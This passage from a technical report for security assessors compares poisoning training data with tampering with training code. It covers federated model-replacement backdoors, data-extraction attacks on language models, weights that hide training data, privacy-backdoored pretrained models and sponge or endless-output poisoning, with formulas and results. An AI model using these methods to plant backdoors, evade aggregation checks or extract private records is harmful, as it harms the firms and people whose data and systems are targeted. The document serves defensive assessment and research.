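- each user's loss is convex, so that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck;
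- the learning rate stays constant;
- the false gradients settle down to a fixed value;
- a user who supplies enough honest data ends up with the model he wants, whatever the others do;
- the penalty is one of a few standard kinds.

The proof replaces the false gradients with a false model. A steady false gradient pulls the shared model just as a user's own model would if it stayed at some fixed point. The attacker can invent examples and label them as a model at that point would. If he supplies enough of them, honest training puts his model at that point.

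The theorem doesn't specify how many examples are enough. In the systems for which Farhadkhani and colleagues verified the fourth condition, each user's loss is a sum over their examples, so a user gains influence by supplying more data. The trigger calculation also used a summed loss, so enough poisoned examples could overcome a fixed penalty.

For linear regression, they showed that one sufficiently extreme invented example is enough. Its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users, and its label in proportion to the square of that number. They acknowledge that basic outlier detection could catch such a point. The attacker could instead use many ordinary-sized examples, but the number required grows with the square of the number of users. This is the same choice as moving an average with one point of 1,001 or with 100 points of 11.

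They also tested the idea on handwritten digits with a simple linear classifier. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to read every digit as the next one up. He succeeded with 2,000 invented images against the 60,000 honest ones, but many of his images had pixel values that no real image can have. A version with valid pixel values worked equally well but required considerably more images. The false-gradient version of the attack failed when the researchers stopped squaring the distance in the penalty, because this limits how strongly any one user can influence the shared model.

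Deep neural networks generally don't meet the fourth condition. Swapping two units in a layer changes the parameters but not the function they compute, so different sets of parameters can suit the user equally well. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the theorem essentially applies if everyone trains only the last layer. The attacker must then find an input that produces a given pattern of values just before that layer, which may be difficult. The example firm trains all its layers, so it can't use the theorem to work out how many documents would have the same effect as an altered line of code.

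Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, ran experiments on deep networks. At each training step, they chose a harmful gradient and searched for pictures whose gradients came close to it. They added these pictures to the batch and compared the damage with the damage from sending the harmful gradient directly.

False gradients reduced a small CIFAR-10 classifier to random guessing even when they made up 1 percent of the batch. When the pictures were poisoned instead, the result depended on the optimizer. Under plain gradient descent, 1 percent of poisoned pictures made three of four runs diverge. Under Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the gradients before each step, poisoned pictures never made the model useless. With 20 percent poison, the strongest version delayed the model's best result from epoch 4 to epoch 34, which could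 be expensive for a firm that pays for processors by the hour. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 67.1 to 61.2 percent.

Bouaziz and colleagues gave both attackers the same unusual access, so that only the difference between gradients and pictures could affect the comparison. The attacker sees the model's parameters after every step and creates new poison for the next one, but can't see the honest examples in the batch. An attacker who only posts text on the web can't do this, and one who could do it to the example firm could probably change the program as well. The experiment shows that data can do more damage to a neural network than many researchers had thought, but it doesn't give outsiders a practical way to cause that damage.

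A fixed set of altered pictures can imitate a false gradient well enough to cause one particular error, so an attacker with this narrower aim doesn't need to watch the training run. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) describes a clean-label attack in which the gradients of the altered pictures point in the same direction as the gradient of a mislabelled example. The attack worked on modern networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

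### One dishonest client

Federated learning allows a more direct comparison, because the same client can carry out either attack. It can put false examples in its own data and run the official training code, or it can alter the code on its device and send the server a false update. The second attack tampers with only part of the training program, since the server still combines the update with those of other clients.

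Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tried both with ten clients, one of them dishonest, on pictures of clothing. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. The server averaged the updates, so each client's update counted for a tenth. The dishonest client multiplied its update by ten to make up for this:

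change in the shared model = (1/10) · (10 · false update) + (honest updates)/10

By the fourth round, the model was 99 percent confident that the sandal was a sneaker, and it still learned to classify other pictures well. The researchers then had the client add 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled as a sneaker, to its own data and train normally. This didn't change how the shared model classified the sandal. Training on the poisoned data could change the direction of the client's update but couldn't scale it up tenfold.

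Data injection is probably stronger in other settings than this result suggests. The attack had no trigger, and the honest clients had many correctly labelled sandals, so the 1,000 copies had to counteract those correct labels. Bhagoji and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 50 mislabelled examples were enough when one party trained on all the data.

The simple boosted update was also easy to detect, because it looked different from the honest updates and reduced accuracy when added alone to the shared model. The researchers got around both checks by alternating between the attack and ordinary training, which kept the update close to those of honest clients. Two aggregation rules meant to withstand dishonest clients didn't stop the attack. One of them, Krum, picks the update closest to its neighbours, and it picked the dishonest client's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

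Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues independently published a similar attack, model replacement, in 2018. The client trains a backdoored model with an extra loss term that penalises it for looking unusual, much like the evasion term in the later attack on loss code. The client then multiplies its update by n/η, where n is the number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. With 100 clients and a learning rate of 1, the multiplier is 100. Bhagoji and colleagues report that boosting the whole update like this works only when the shared model has nearly finished training.

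Both studies gave the attacker a large share of the clients in a round or a large multiplier. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that such conditions rarely occur in real systems. Some published attacks assume an attacker who controls 25 percent of the clients. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones.

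They tested much smaller shares with attacks meant to reduce general accuracy. The server took a plain average of the updates, with no defence. The table gives the shared model's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1 percent of clients falsify data | 0.01 percent of clients falsify updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
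| Purchase, shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

False updates from a tenth as many dishonest clients did more damage than false data on all three datasets. But even 0.01 percent of a billion phones is 100,000, and an attacker would have to replace the software on each of them. In most settings, existing robust aggregation rules kept the loss of accuracy from either attack below 1 percent, even when the attacker controlled 1 percent of the clients. These figures don't apply to backdoors, which the study left out.

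Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that limiting how much data each client may contribute works well against false data. This helps explain why Farhadkhani and colleagues say that Shejwalkar and colleagues wrongly called false gradients unrealistic. The equivalence theorem assumes that a dishonest user can supply as much data as he needs, which such a limit prevents. The theorem also concerns convex models with a personal model for each user, so both groups can be right about the systems they studied.

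In federations of up to a hundred institutions, such as banks or hospitals, false data had no effect even with plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect false updates to be a minor risk there too, because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software. They didn't test this, and a compromised software library could corrupt an honest hospital's training program as easily as anyone else's.

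More recent work treats the two attacks as complementary. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents FLPoison, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. The researchers built it because earlier studies had often tested defences against false data and against false updates separately. Eight of the attacks falsify updates, two falsify data, and five combine poisoned data with changes to the client's training or its update. The first eight mostly aim to degrade the model's overall performance, while the combined attacks mostly plant backdoors.

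Two of the combined attacks use the advantage that the trigger weight illustrated. The edge-case backdoor uses inputs that are rare in ordinary data, so honest clients have few examples that contradict it. Neurotoxin changes only the parameters that honest clients rarely change, which makes the backdoor last longer. An attacker who can only supply data can choose rare inputs but can't restrict which parameters the optimizer changes.

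Falsifying updates also requires more access. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists data poisoning as possible for both insiders and outsiders, but model poisoning only for insiders. An outsider can influence the data an honest client collects, but has to take over a client to scale up the update it sends.

Boosting can also work on the example firm's rented processors, even though the firm has no clients. Large training runs commonly divide each batch among many machines and average the gradients. If the firm uses 64 machines, altered code on one of them can multiply a false gradient by 64, just as the dishonest client multiplied its update by ten. The gradient from a poisoned document processed on the same machine is not multiplied in this way. An assessor should therefore treat anyone who can change the code on a single machine as able to tamper with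 the whole run.

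## Tracing how training data can leak

Altered training code can read the training data but an injected document can't, so an attacker who only supplies data has to extract other people's records from the finished model. An assessor can compare the two attacks by asking how a secret gets into the model and how the attacker extracts it.

A model can memorise secrets from its training data without an attacker's help. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes experiments in which neural networks memorised rare, random strings long before they reached their best performance. Memorisation is therefore a normal part of training, and it happens even if nobody trains the model for too long. A model that has memorised a secret number may still rank thousands of other numbers above it, which makes the secret hard for an outsider to pick out, but injected data can make this easier.

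### Making one record stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studpies an attacker who adds examples to the training data once and can afterwards only query the finished model. Its simplest test is membership inference, or finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data come from a medical trial, membership alone may reveal a diagnosis.

The attacker wants the victim's copy of the record to make as large a difference as possible. Adding more copies to make the model memorise the record would be a mistake, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the victim's copy was in the data. For example, a classifier might label a picture by a majority vote of the five most similar training pictures. The attacker adds two copies of the target picture with the correct label, two with a wrong label, and one almost identical picture with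 the same wrong label. If the victim's picture is in the data, it joins the four copies and the correct label wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the near-copy takes the fifth place and the wrong label wins.

Mislabelled copies of the target have a similar effect on neural networks, even though these don't count votes. For one picture of a ship, a clean model's confidence in the correct label was at least 99.98 percent whether or not the picture was in the training data. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, it ranged from 0.4 to 28.5 percent when the picture was in the data and from 0 to 2.4 percent when it wasn't. Any confidence above 2.4 percent therefore showed that the picture was in the training data.

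In a test on 250 CIFAR-10 pictures, adding eight mislabelled copies of each to the training data raised the share of training pictures that the attack identified from 7 to 59 percent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The pictures that had been hardest to identify lost the most protection. Among the hardest 5 percent, four copies raised the share from 0.1 to 43 percent, so a person with an unremarkable record isn't safe from this attack. The attacker must already have the picture or one much like it.

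For a language model, the secret was a six-digit number that followed a 125-token passage in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on this text, then ranked all million possible numbers by the loss that the model gave them. They measured the leak as exposure, in bits:

exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the true number)

A number ranked first has an exposure of 19.9 bits, and one ranked thousandth has 10. Numbers such as 123456 have a low loss under every language model, so the attacker can improve the ranking by comparing the losses with those of similar models that he trained without the secret. He can also inject copies of the passage followed by a row of zeros. The model then assigns every other number a very low probability in that position, and the true one stands out more. He may also be able to choose the passage, for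 example by designing the form that users fill in.

| Attacker's method | Average exposure, in bits |
|---|---|
| Ranking by loss only | 3.1 |
| Poison, no comparison models | 7.3 |
| Comparison models, no poison | 7.4 |
| Comparison models and 64 injected passages | 9.2 |
| The same, with a passage the attacker chose | 11.4 |

With the last method, the attacker found half of the numbers in fewer than 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 using comparison models without poison. The 64 passages made up about 0.3 percent of the data. The attacker needs the model's loss on each candidate, so the attack may fail against a service that returns only text. The attacker also has to know roughly the last eight tokens before the secret.

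### Teaching a model to memorise

The attack in *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) extracts private data using only the text that the model writes. The attacker adds poisoned sentences to the training data that resemble the records they hope to steal. One example is a biography of Alexander Hamilton followed by "social security number is not:" and some invented digits. Training on such sentences teaches the model to memorise digits that follow this kind of text, and the word "not" makes it less likely to repeat the invented ones. When the model is later trained on a real record of the same kind, it memorises that person's number too. The attacker then prompts it with a similar biography, and it may complete the text with the real number.

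In most tests, a model with 2.8 billion parameters learned from company e-mails in which a 12-digit secret appeared twice. Panda and colleagues repeated each test at least 100 times and counted only exact matches. Without poison, the model never produced the secret. Fifty random sentences with invented digits gave a success rate of about 10 percent, and the Hamilton biography gave about 40 percent. Changing the names and other details in the attacker's prompt raised the rate to as much as 80 percent and meant that he didn't have to know the exact text before the secret. Larger models leaked more, and the largest had 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as the example firm's model.

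Poisoned text can make a model leak a secret that it sees only much later in training. The researchers inserted 50 poisoned sentences a third of the way through pretraining, then trained on clean text for 10,000 steps before the secret appeared. They could extract it about 30 percent of the time. With a fully pretrained model, the rate was just under 10 percent. Somebody who can only post text on the web might therefore be able to prepare a model to leak records that its owner adds during fine-tuning, using far less text than the gibberish backdoor requires. But the researchers put each poisoned sentence in a separate batch and used a single collection of Wikipedia articles for the clean steps, so the effect might not last as long in a full pretraining run.

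The secret itself fades faster. The model could often still produce it 400 clean steps later, but never after 1,000. If the example firm goes through its 50,000 fine-tuning examples once, in batches of 50, fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps. By the end, the model probably couldn't produce a number from the first batches, but it might still produce one from the last few hundred steps. Each additional pass through the data would reinforce the number.

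Both of these attacks require querying the finished model, so a firm that keeps its model internal is exposed mainly to its own staff.

### The same leak through code and through data

Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, caused one kind of leak in both ways, which allows a direct comparison. Their attacker knows what a record looks like, for example a staff form with a field for a social security number, but doesn't know the number. He adds decoys, which are copies of the form with random numbers. If he can also change the program, he alters the loss:

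L_total = Σ L(real records) − α · Σ L(decoys)

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the decoys while lowering the loss on the real records. The real number is then the only one with a low loss in that field, and the attacker can extract it by prompting the model with the start of the form. This worked for up to 100 percent of secrets in language models.

An attacker without access to the training program puts a short string of tokens in front of each decoy, chosen so that ordinary training on the decoy moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as the altered loss would. Geiping's clean-label attack on images used the same idea. Poisoning the data alone leaked up to 86 percent of secrets.

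Both figures are best results, so a typical run could show a different gap. They suggest that a well-informed attacker can cause this leak almost as well through data as through code. The attacker needs a substitute model with the same design as the victim's, which is easiest to get if the victim fine-tunes a public model. Someone who controls the code doesn't need decoys, because code that handles the records can copy them.

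### Code that hides the data in the model

Malicious code that can reach the internet can send the training data out directly, which is ordinary theft. Hiding the data in the model is useful mainly when the training machines are isolated but the firm later publishes the model or sells access to it.

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, assumed an attacker who supplies the training code but never sees the data or the training run. After training, the attacker gets either the model's parameters or only its answers.

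With access to the parameters, he can use bits that hardly affect the model. A 32-bit parameter has one bit for its sign, 8 for its scale and 23 for its digits. After normal training, the code overwrites the last bits of each parameter with compressed training data. Overwriting the last 16 changes a parameter by less than 0.8 percent. The capacity is the number of parameters times the number of spare bits:

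10,000,000 × 16 bits = 160,000,000 bits = 20 megabytes

The 7 billion parameters of the example firm's model would hold 14 gigabytes. If the firm's 50,000 fine-tuning examples average 2,000 bytes each, they total 100 megabytes and would fit 140 times over. The pretraining text wouldn't fit, but the attacker could collect most of it from the web.

The code can also store data during training by adding a term to the loss. One such term falls when the parameters rise and fall together with a list of secret values, such as the brightness of the pixels in the training pictures:

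extra loss = −λ · |correlation between parameters and secret values|

The attacker rescales the finished parameters to recover approximate pictures. A different term uses only the signs of the parameters, with plus for 1 and minus for 0, and penalises every parameter with the wrong sign. This stores one bit per parameter, so 10 million parameters hold 1.25 megabytes.

An attacker who can't read the model's parameters can instead hide the data in extra training examples. The malicious training program uses a fixed rule to generate inputs, such as pictures with a single bright pixel, and gives them labels that encode bits of the training data. The model memorises these labels while it learns its real task. The attacker then generates the same inputs, sends them to the finished model and recovers the data from its answers.

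Song and colleagues tried all four encodings on a model with 460,000 parameters that classified faces as male or female. The table shows how many training pictures each encoding could hide. The first count is the capacity without compression.

| Encoding | Pictures | Average pixel error, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 bits | 460 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Correlated values | 200 | 15.0 | −0.16 |
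| Signs | 25 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Extra memorised examples | 17 | 11.4 | −0.50 |

On a set of newsgroup posts, the low-order bits held 70 percent of the training data with almost no change in accuracy.

The extra examples are more conspicuous than the other encodings. Each picture has 2,500 pixels at 4 bits each, and this classifier gives only one bit per answer, so the attacker needs 10,000 queries per face. The 17 faces took 170,000 invented examples, three times as many as the real ones, which would make each pass through the data about four times as long. A language model could give several bits per answer because each output is one of thousands of tokens, but Song and colleagues did not test any text-generating models. When they tried to store more than 4 bits per answer in a classifier with over 500 categories, training failed to converge.

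An attacker who can only inject data can't use any of these encodings. The labels of the invented examples contain training records that he has never seen, so only code that can read those records can write the labels. He has to rely on the model to memorise the records.

### What rounding removes

Developers often compress a model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits, which saves memory. Song and colleagues left the study of compression as a defence to later work, so for now we can only infer its effect on each encoding.

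Cutting a 32-bit parameter down to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, removes the last 16 bits, which hold all the hidden data in the 20-megabyte example. Song and colleagues point out that random noise in those bits would also destroy the hidden data, without harming the model. An attacker who expects this could use the last of the remaining bits instead. The tested models tolerated the loss of 18 to 22 of their 32 bits, which would leave 2 to 6 spare bits in the shorter format.

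The other encodings should survive moderate rounding. In the correlated encoding, rounding adds a small error to each stored value, so pictures become slightly coarser. Even 4 bits might be enough, because the memorised examples stored pictures in 16 shades of grey and the faces were still recognisable. A sign survives unless its parameter rounds to zero. Song and colleagues found that the sign encoding draws parameters towards zero, so coarse rounding might erase more signs than in an ordinary model. The memorised examples survive as long as the rounded model gives the same answers to the invented inputs, which the firm wouldn't think to test.

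### Pre-trained parameters that trap later data

An attacker can also capture training data without changing the dataset or the training program. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the parameters of a pre-trained model before a victim fine-tuned it. The victim's unaltered program then writes some of the fine-tuning examples into the model. This is model poisoning under the definitions used here, and it falls between the two threat models. The attacker has no access to the training run, as in data poisoning, but can recover whole records, as in an attack on the training program.

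The trap is a single unit in the network, with weights w and an offset b:

h = max(0, w·x + b)

Suppose a unit has weights w = (1, 1) and offset b = −4. The example x = (2, 3) makes its output h equal 1. If the derivative of the loss with respect to h is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update changes w by (−1, −1.5) and b by −0.5. The attacker knows the original values, so he can divide the change in w by the change in b to get (2, 3), the victim's example. The update leaves w at (0, −0.5) and b at −4.5. The unit now outputs zero for every input without negative values, so its gradient is also zero and those inputs can't overwrite the captured example.

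Feng and Tramèr built such traps into BERT and an image model, ViT. They recovered recognisable greyscale images and some nearly perfect sentences. A trap that fails to close can ruin the model, so they set fewer traps than the classifier had categories and reported runs in which the model stayed useful. They assumed that the victim fine-tunes every parameter for a classification task, and left LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, for later work.

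The attacker normally needs the fine-tuned parameters to recover the data that the traps captured. With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could reconstruct an input only from a simple model, and doing so took just under 10,000 queries. But queries were enough for perfect membership inference on a record that the attacker had chosen in advance. Wen and colleagues, in a separate 2024 paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, used tampered models to make membership inference more precise, including on models that generate text. They recommend that publishers release checksums, which would let users detect an altered copy of a public model but not tampering by the publisher before release.

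Merging, in which a developer combines the parameters of several models into one, carries a similar risk without any further training. In *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to memorise personal details and recite them in response to special requests. After a victim merges this model with others, the attacker sends the same requests to the merged model, hoping it will recite details the other models had memorised. Guo and colleagues note that most of the models people merge come from open-source communities and have not been rigorously audited.

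The example firm trains its own model, but anyone who can edit the saved parameters between pretraining and fine-tuning could still set the same traps for the contractors' examples.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single training record has much influence on the finished model. It compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and covers anything that an attacker might observe:

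P(observation from D) ≤ e^ε · P(observation from D′) + δ

A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits each example's gradient and adds noise, as gradient shaping does. Ignoring δ, the table shows what the formula permits for a secret that occurs in one record.

| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can identify, with 0.1 percent false alarms | Highest chance of producing a random 12-digit number |
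|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 percent | 2.7 in a trillion |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5 percent | 55 in a trillion |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97 percent | 3 in a billion |

An ε of 8 therefore hardly limits membership inference but still protects a long random number. In practice, δ is usually larger than the chances in the last column, so it determines the actual limit. If the number occurs in two records, the effective ε doubles, which raises the last figure to about 9 in a million, and the contribution of δ also grows.

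The guarantee holds for any dataset, including one with injected examples, so it also applies to poison that makes other people's records easier to extract. Tramèr and colleagues made this argument but tested a simpler defence, a cap on each example's loss. A moderate cap greatly weakened the attack on chosen pictures, but it had no effect against an attacker who supplied half of the data and gave all of those examples the same label.

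Al Mamun and colleagues report that DP-SGD stopped their models from writing out the secret, but that an attacker who can query the loss could still find it. He scores each candidate number by how much the loss rises when he changes it slightly:

score = (average loss on altered versions − loss on the candidate) / loss on the candidate

A candidate with a loss of 2 scores 2 if its altered versions average 6, but 0.1 if they average 2.2. The candidate with the highest score is probably the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues say that this method works at privacy budgets that leave the model usable. Their result can't violate a valid differential privacy guarantee, because the formula covers loss queries as well as written answers. It must depend on conditions in which the guarantee is weak, such as a large budget, a secret that occurs in many records, or a short list of candidates. With 100 candidates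 and a budget of 8, the formula allows almost certain success. An assessor should therefore ask for the budget and the number of records that one secret can appear in, since a model trained with differential privacy may have strong protection or almost none.

The guarantee also holds for a model with tampered starting parameters. However, developers often accept large budgets because they expect real attacks to leak much less than the formula permits. Feng and Tramèr showed that tampering can remove this margin. Their attack on an image model whose main layers stayed frozen came close to the theoretical limit using only queries to the finished model. They conclude that budgets above 8, which at least one production system has used, are unsafe if the model's supplier isn't trustworthy.

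If the attacker has altered the training program, the firm can't rely on the guarantee, because the gradient limit and the noise are part of that program. Song and colleagues note that research on private training assumes a public algorithm that everyone has agreed on. Altered code could skip the noise, or write training data into the low-order bits after DP-SGD has finished. It could also leave DP-SGD intact and copy each record into many examples. In the attack on the face classifier, the code spread a single face over 10,000 invented examples, and DP-SGD would have limited each example's influence separately.

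## Costing wasted computation in training and in use

An attacker can waste a firm's computation during training, or make the finished model use more computation for every answer. Malicious code can copy a firm's records in seconds, but these attacks do more damage the longer they run, so their cost depends largely on how soon somebody notices.

Kawamoto and colleagues treat only the extra computation that the finished model uses as specific to machine learning. Most attacks that waste a training run fall under ordinary security standards instead. They are sabotage, for which ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024, or theft of machine time, as when hidden code mines cryptocurrency on a firm's processors.

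### Computation lost during training

Altered code can stall a run, slow it down or damage the model. A stall is the easiest to notice. The machines that share a batch wait for one another before starting the next step, so if one stops responding, the whole run stops, and an engineer will probably investigate within the hour.

A slower run attracts less attention. Suppose each step takes four seconds, and altered code on one machine adds a 0.4-second pause to each step. The run then takes 10 percent longer. Engineers may blame the network or a worn processor, since both cause similar delays in runs that nobody has tampered with. The delay appears only in the time per step. The loss curve, which plots the loss against the number of steps, looks normal because the program still does the same calculations in the same order.

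Malicious training code can ruin a model while the training speed and loss curve look normal. The altered program also records the loss, so it can record false numbers. Even an accurate curve can fail to show the damage. If the data loader serves only a tenth of the data, ten times over, the loss still falls because the model memorises the repeated examples. If the attacker alters the code that saves the parameters, the curve is accurate but the saved files are useless. A backdoor planted through the loss code may barely affect the curve, yet a firm that discovers it may have to discard the model.

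The rental cost of the lost work is easy to calculate:

cost = processors × price per hour × hours of work lost

Assume that a developer rents 1,000 processors at $2 an hour each, or $48,000 a day.

| Effect of the altered code | Discovery | Hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the run | After 1 hour | 1 | $2,000 |
| Makes a 30-day run 10 percent longer | Never | 72 | $144,000 |
| Spoils the model from the start | After 10 days | 240 | $480,000 |

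The most obvious attack therefore costs the victim the least. Saved copies of the parameters can reduce the loss from a spoiled run. If the damage began after six days and the developer has a sound copy from that point, the developer loses four days' work, or $192,000. But the developer has to know when the damage began, and altered code can stay inactive until some condition is met.

The example firm has much less to lose. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

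6 × 7 billion × 140 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ operations

If a processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second, pretraining takes about 4,100 processor-hours and costs about $8,200 at the same price. For this firm, the delay and the engineers' time would probably cost more than the computation.

### When injected data forces a retraining

A poisoned document can't normally stall or slow a training run, because the program processes its tokens at the same speed as any others. A malformed file might crash the data loader, but that is an ordinary software fault. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, poisoned examples made a model learn more slowly, but the attacker could watch the model throughout training. Someone who only posts text on the web could more realistically waste training computation by making the finished model so untrustworthy that its owner retrains it.

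Retraining is cheap if the poison is in the fine-tuning data. The firm can go back to the pretrained parameters, remove the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning. The 50,000 fine-tuning examples, at about 500 tokens each, total 25 million tokens, or less than 0.02 percent of the pretraining text. One pass through them costs at most a couple of dollars in processor time, far less than finding the bad examples would cost.

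Poison in the pretraining data takes more computation to remove. The firm could resume from a copy saved before the first poisoned document, but if 250 poisoned documents are scattered through the run, the first will probably appear within the first thousand or so steps, so the firm would have to repeat nearly all of pretraining. It might avoid this if it knows the trigger and can block it in users' requests, or if it judges the planted behaviour harmless.

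An attacker might force a retraining even if his backdoor doesn't work. If he proves publicly that his documents are in the dataset, customers may demand a model trained without them.

### Sponge poisoning

Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. These multiplications can be common in neural networks, since many units output zero for any given input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite a measurement in which 44 percent of operations, on average, involved a zero. Earlier researchers had crafted inputs, called sponge examples, that drain a device's battery by activating more units. Cinà and colleagues moved the attack to training, so that every ordinary input uses more energy.

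Their method subtracts an energy term, E, from the usual loss on a chosen part of the data:

L_sponge = Σ L(all examples) − λ · Σ E(chosen examples)

E = Σ φ² / (φ² + σ), summed over all units

Here φ is a unit's output, λ sets the strength of the attack and σ is a small constant. With σ at 0.0001, an output of 0 adds nothing to E, an output of 0.01 adds 0.5 and an output of 0.1 adds 0.99, so E roughly counts the active units. Outputs above 0.1 add almost nothing more, so training can raise E by activating many units slightly, without much effect on the model's predictions. When Cinà and colleagues rewarded larger outputs instead, energy use mostly didn't rise, and one model's accuracy fell from 77 to 19 percent.

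Cinà and colleagues' sponge poisoning algorithm never changes a picture or a label. It adds the energy term to the update for each example in a chosen set. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) uses the same algorithm, and *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) explicitly describes an attacker who modifies the loss function. Other researchers nevertheless often describe sponge poisoning as an attack through data. Kawamoto and colleagues classify it as data poisoning, and *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an adversary who controls a fraction of the training data. Cinà and colleagues invite this reading by calling the chosen examples the "poisoning set".

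Cinà and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outsourced trainer or controls some of the updates in federated learning. They leave to future work an attacker who has access to a few training examples but can't tamper with the learning algorithm. Sponge poisoning as they tested it is therefore program tampering, or model poisoning under the AIST definitions. The word "poisoning" doesn't identify the type of attack, because Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, uses it for both injected samples and tampering with the training algorithm. A firm that relied on how AIST files sponge poisoning might search its dataset for it and find nothing.

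The table shows results for three image classifiers when the attacker altered 15 percent of the updates. The energy figures come from a simulator of a zero-skipping chip.

| Pictures and model | Energy used, as a percentage of use without zero-skipping | Rise in energy use | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.9 → 92.2 | 23 percent | 92.3 → 90.9 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 70.8 → 95.6 | 35 percent | 93.3 → 93.2 |
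| Faces, VGG-16 | 62.7 → 98.4 | 57 percent | 77.1 → 79.7 |

Altering only 5 percent of the updates gave almost the same results. In the faces experiment, the attack cancelled nearly all of the chip's energy savings. If a clean model uses 62.7 percent of the full energy, an attack can raise its use by at most about 59 percent (1/0.627 − 1). On a processor that doesn't skip zeros, the attack should have little effect. Many language models also use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so the example firm is a poor target.

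Cinà and colleagues also tried to repair the models by reversing the sign of the energy term and training further. This brought the faces model below its original energy use, but the traffic-sign model in the table improved only from 95.6 to 91.2 percent and lost 2.9 points of accuracy. The repair took about as much computation as training a new model, so they advise users to discard the old one.

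### Answers that don't stop

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sponge poisoning as a backdoor that lengthens a language model's output. The 2022 experiments used image classifiers and no trigger, but other researchers have since built such backdoors for language models.

A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The time and energy this takes grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first tried asking for long answers, for example by telling a model to repeat a word thousands of times. Across 125 such requests, each of seven models averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens per answer. The researchers found that the longest example in the fine-tuning data limits how much a model will write, so an attacker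 can raise the limit by adding a longer example.

One poisoning attack used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with nine clean examples and one very long repetitive one, and cost less than $1. On 100 requests to repeat something, GPT-4o's average answer grew from 489 tokens to 16,384, the maximum allowed. GPT-4o mini's grew from 584 to the same maximum. The quality and length of answers to ordinary questions hardly changed.

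Gao and colleagues poisoned only one example, but it made up 10 percent of the data. They always used ten examples in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether one poisoned example would be enough among the example firm's 50,000. The form of the poisoned example also mattered. A long article or a long piece of source code didn't produce the effect, even when the researchers repeated the request from that example.

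They also considered an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and wants a trigger that works with any request. They poisoned 1 percent of Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 examples, and removed the end marker from the poisoned answers. In the strongest version, they also changed the loss on those answers:

L_DoS = L + λ · (average log-probability of the end marker)

Lowering this loss makes the end marker less likely at every position. The table gives the average length in tokens of answers to requests containing the trigger.

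| Model | No poison | Normal answers without end marker | Repetitive answers without end marker | Altered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Altering the loss made the answers 1.7 to 3.7 times as long as training on the repetitive examples did. A contractor may be unable to supply even the repetitive examples, because the firm's training code usually adds the end marker to whatever answer the contractor writes. Someone who can change that code can remove the marker without altering the loss.

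Counting tokens can miss the damage when a model acts as an agent, because a short answer can keep the machine occupied for a long time. Gao and colleagues trained agents to respond to the trigger by writing a program that never finishes or by telling the computer to wait for more than a day. With 1 percent poison, programming agents did this every time. With 20 percent poison, agents that operate a computer did it in 90 to 100 percent of cases. The agent attacks used the ordinary loss, so a contractor who can supply enough examples could attempt them too.

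### Reasoning at needless length

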